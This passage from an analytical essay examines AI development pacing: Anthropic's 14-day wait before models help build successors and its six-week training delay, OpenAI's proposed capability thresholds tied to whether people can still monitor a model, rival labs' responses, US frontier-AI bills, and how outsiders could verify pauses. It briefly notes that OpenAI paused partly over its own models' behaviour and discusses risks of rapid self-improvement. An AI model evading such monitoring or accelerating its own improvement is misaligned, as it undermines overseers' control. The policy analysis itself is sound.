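If every new model has to wait before it helps build its successor, the wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. No company trains a new generation every two weeks, so Anthropic's 14-day rule barely slows progress today. It would begin to matter if the cycle became very short, which is the danger Amodei has in mind, though staff could still use the previous model during the wait. For now, the rule's main benefit may be that staff have two weeks to study a new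 model before relying on it.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month one.

| Lead | Share that six weeks uses up |
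|---|---|
| 12 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 3 months | 46% |

The last row roughly describes Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google when it is ahead at all, so it risks losing much more to them than to China. The row may also apply to China by some measures, since Raschka found the best open model, which is Chinese, only 93 days behind the best closed one in early December. The table's figures assume that the other developers continue at full speed. But delaying the next Claude would also slightly slow Chinese developers that learn partly from Claude's answers.

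The comparison shows a problem with Amodei's plan. In September he hoped to gain a year or two. Six weeks is about 12% of one year, and a lead of 6 to 12 months can't cover the rest unless Chinese developers slow down too. He has said coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That seems possible for a delay of a few months, but not for two years without China's agreement or much tighter limits on its chips. He supports three bills intended to restrain China and welcomes a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is effectively larger than Amodei believes, and that other ways of slowing China are good enough to make this objection fairly weak.

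Critics doubt that the delay matters much. TechTrenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the products that currently bring in money came out before the announcement.

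The October disclosure makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement in a share prospectus can bring legal trouble. TechTrenches accepts that something moved. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### OpenAI's answer and the other rivals

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman's call for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". OpenAI would let these limits rise as safety methods improved. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold, and shared standards would keep careful companies from losing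 out to careless ones. The essay appeared on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI may have planned it well before seeing Amodei's.

Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI can improve itself, while OpenAI's thresholds limit how capable it can become before its developer proves something. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity the most promising basis for the thresholds, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in ten each time has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

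Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that improves fairly smoothly as models grow. But companies would have to measure it on the same hidden text and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into fragments. It also captures little of what a model learns in later training, when developers reward it for completing tasks, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to hack. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor a model, which is closer to the real concern.

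Whether any rival has matched Anthropic's delay depends on what counts as a match.

| Company | Position on slowing together | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Supports shared limits | Slowed development in August; paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed a version | Held Gemini 4 Argon back for two weeks, then continued releasing new models |
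| xAI | Musk endorsed a version | No comparable delay announced |
| Meta | Prefers competition and liability | No comparable delay announced |

OpenAI has a good claim to have slowed down first. Its pauses still count, though they were partly a response to its own models' behaviour, while Anthropic acted without a new incident. Google seems to have done the least of the three leading developers. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that its employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. By 4 December, four days after Anthropic's announcement, no rival appears to have postponed a major training run in response, though that is very little time to change such a plan.

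### Bills in Congress

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would impose the waiting period on self-improvement and block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

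Mowshowitz supports most of this but thinks Meta or xAI could easily write a risk assessment that satisfies the law without being honest. He wants Amodei to explain what would happen after a bad audit.

Congress had already been discussing milder measures. Tech Policy Press (2026) lists a July bill from Senator Mark Warner for testing frontier models before deployment, and another from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to be able to shut their models down. In September, Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump thought existing powers were adequate, so such a bill was unlikely to pass.

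By 4 December, Transformer had counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Indirect |
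| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Could delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would explicitly give the government power over speed, and most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. Amodei fears a dangerous swarm could become possible sooner, in 6 to 12 months. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that reserved its strictest outside reviews for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Thresholds like these would spare small challengers the heaviest costs, but they could also miss a well-funded laboratory that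 had not started selling anything.

Anthropic's position on state laws has been inconsistent. Its leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden significant parts of those laws, which angered Nathan Calvin and other supporters of state regulation. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, which is much closer to what Calvin wanted. Publishing the text Anthropic now supports would be more reassuring, since the essay and the draft can't both describe what it asks legislators for.

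### What outsiders would have to verify

Anthropic said in June that a credible pause needs several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped. It also needs terms for what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides, all of which Anthropic sets itself for its own delay.

An agreement on pacing can hold only if outsiders know each company's plans in advance. Otherwise, a developer that had always planned to start training in January could claim to have postponed the run from November. Large runs use enormous numbers of chips for weeks, so an evaluator with access to the computing records could tell fairly easily when one started. Smaller experiments are harder to count, and a company that keeps finding better training methods during a delay can make up some of the time afterwards.

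Evaluators would also have to check how staff use new models. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, but an experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, as training on human judgements did. A company that classifies its own experiments will be tempted to call the useful ones safety research, so someone outside the company should see the records and decide doubtful cases.

The results have to reach rivals quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, pacing can collapse if one firm takes a long time to notice another's actions. METR's review of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks, almost twice as long as the postponement of the training run. A full investigation will always be slow, but evaluators could report every week whether a company had kept to its limit, without revealing how its models work. If each company hired the evaluator separately, these reports would also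 carry less antitrust risk than rivals exchanging their training schedules directly.
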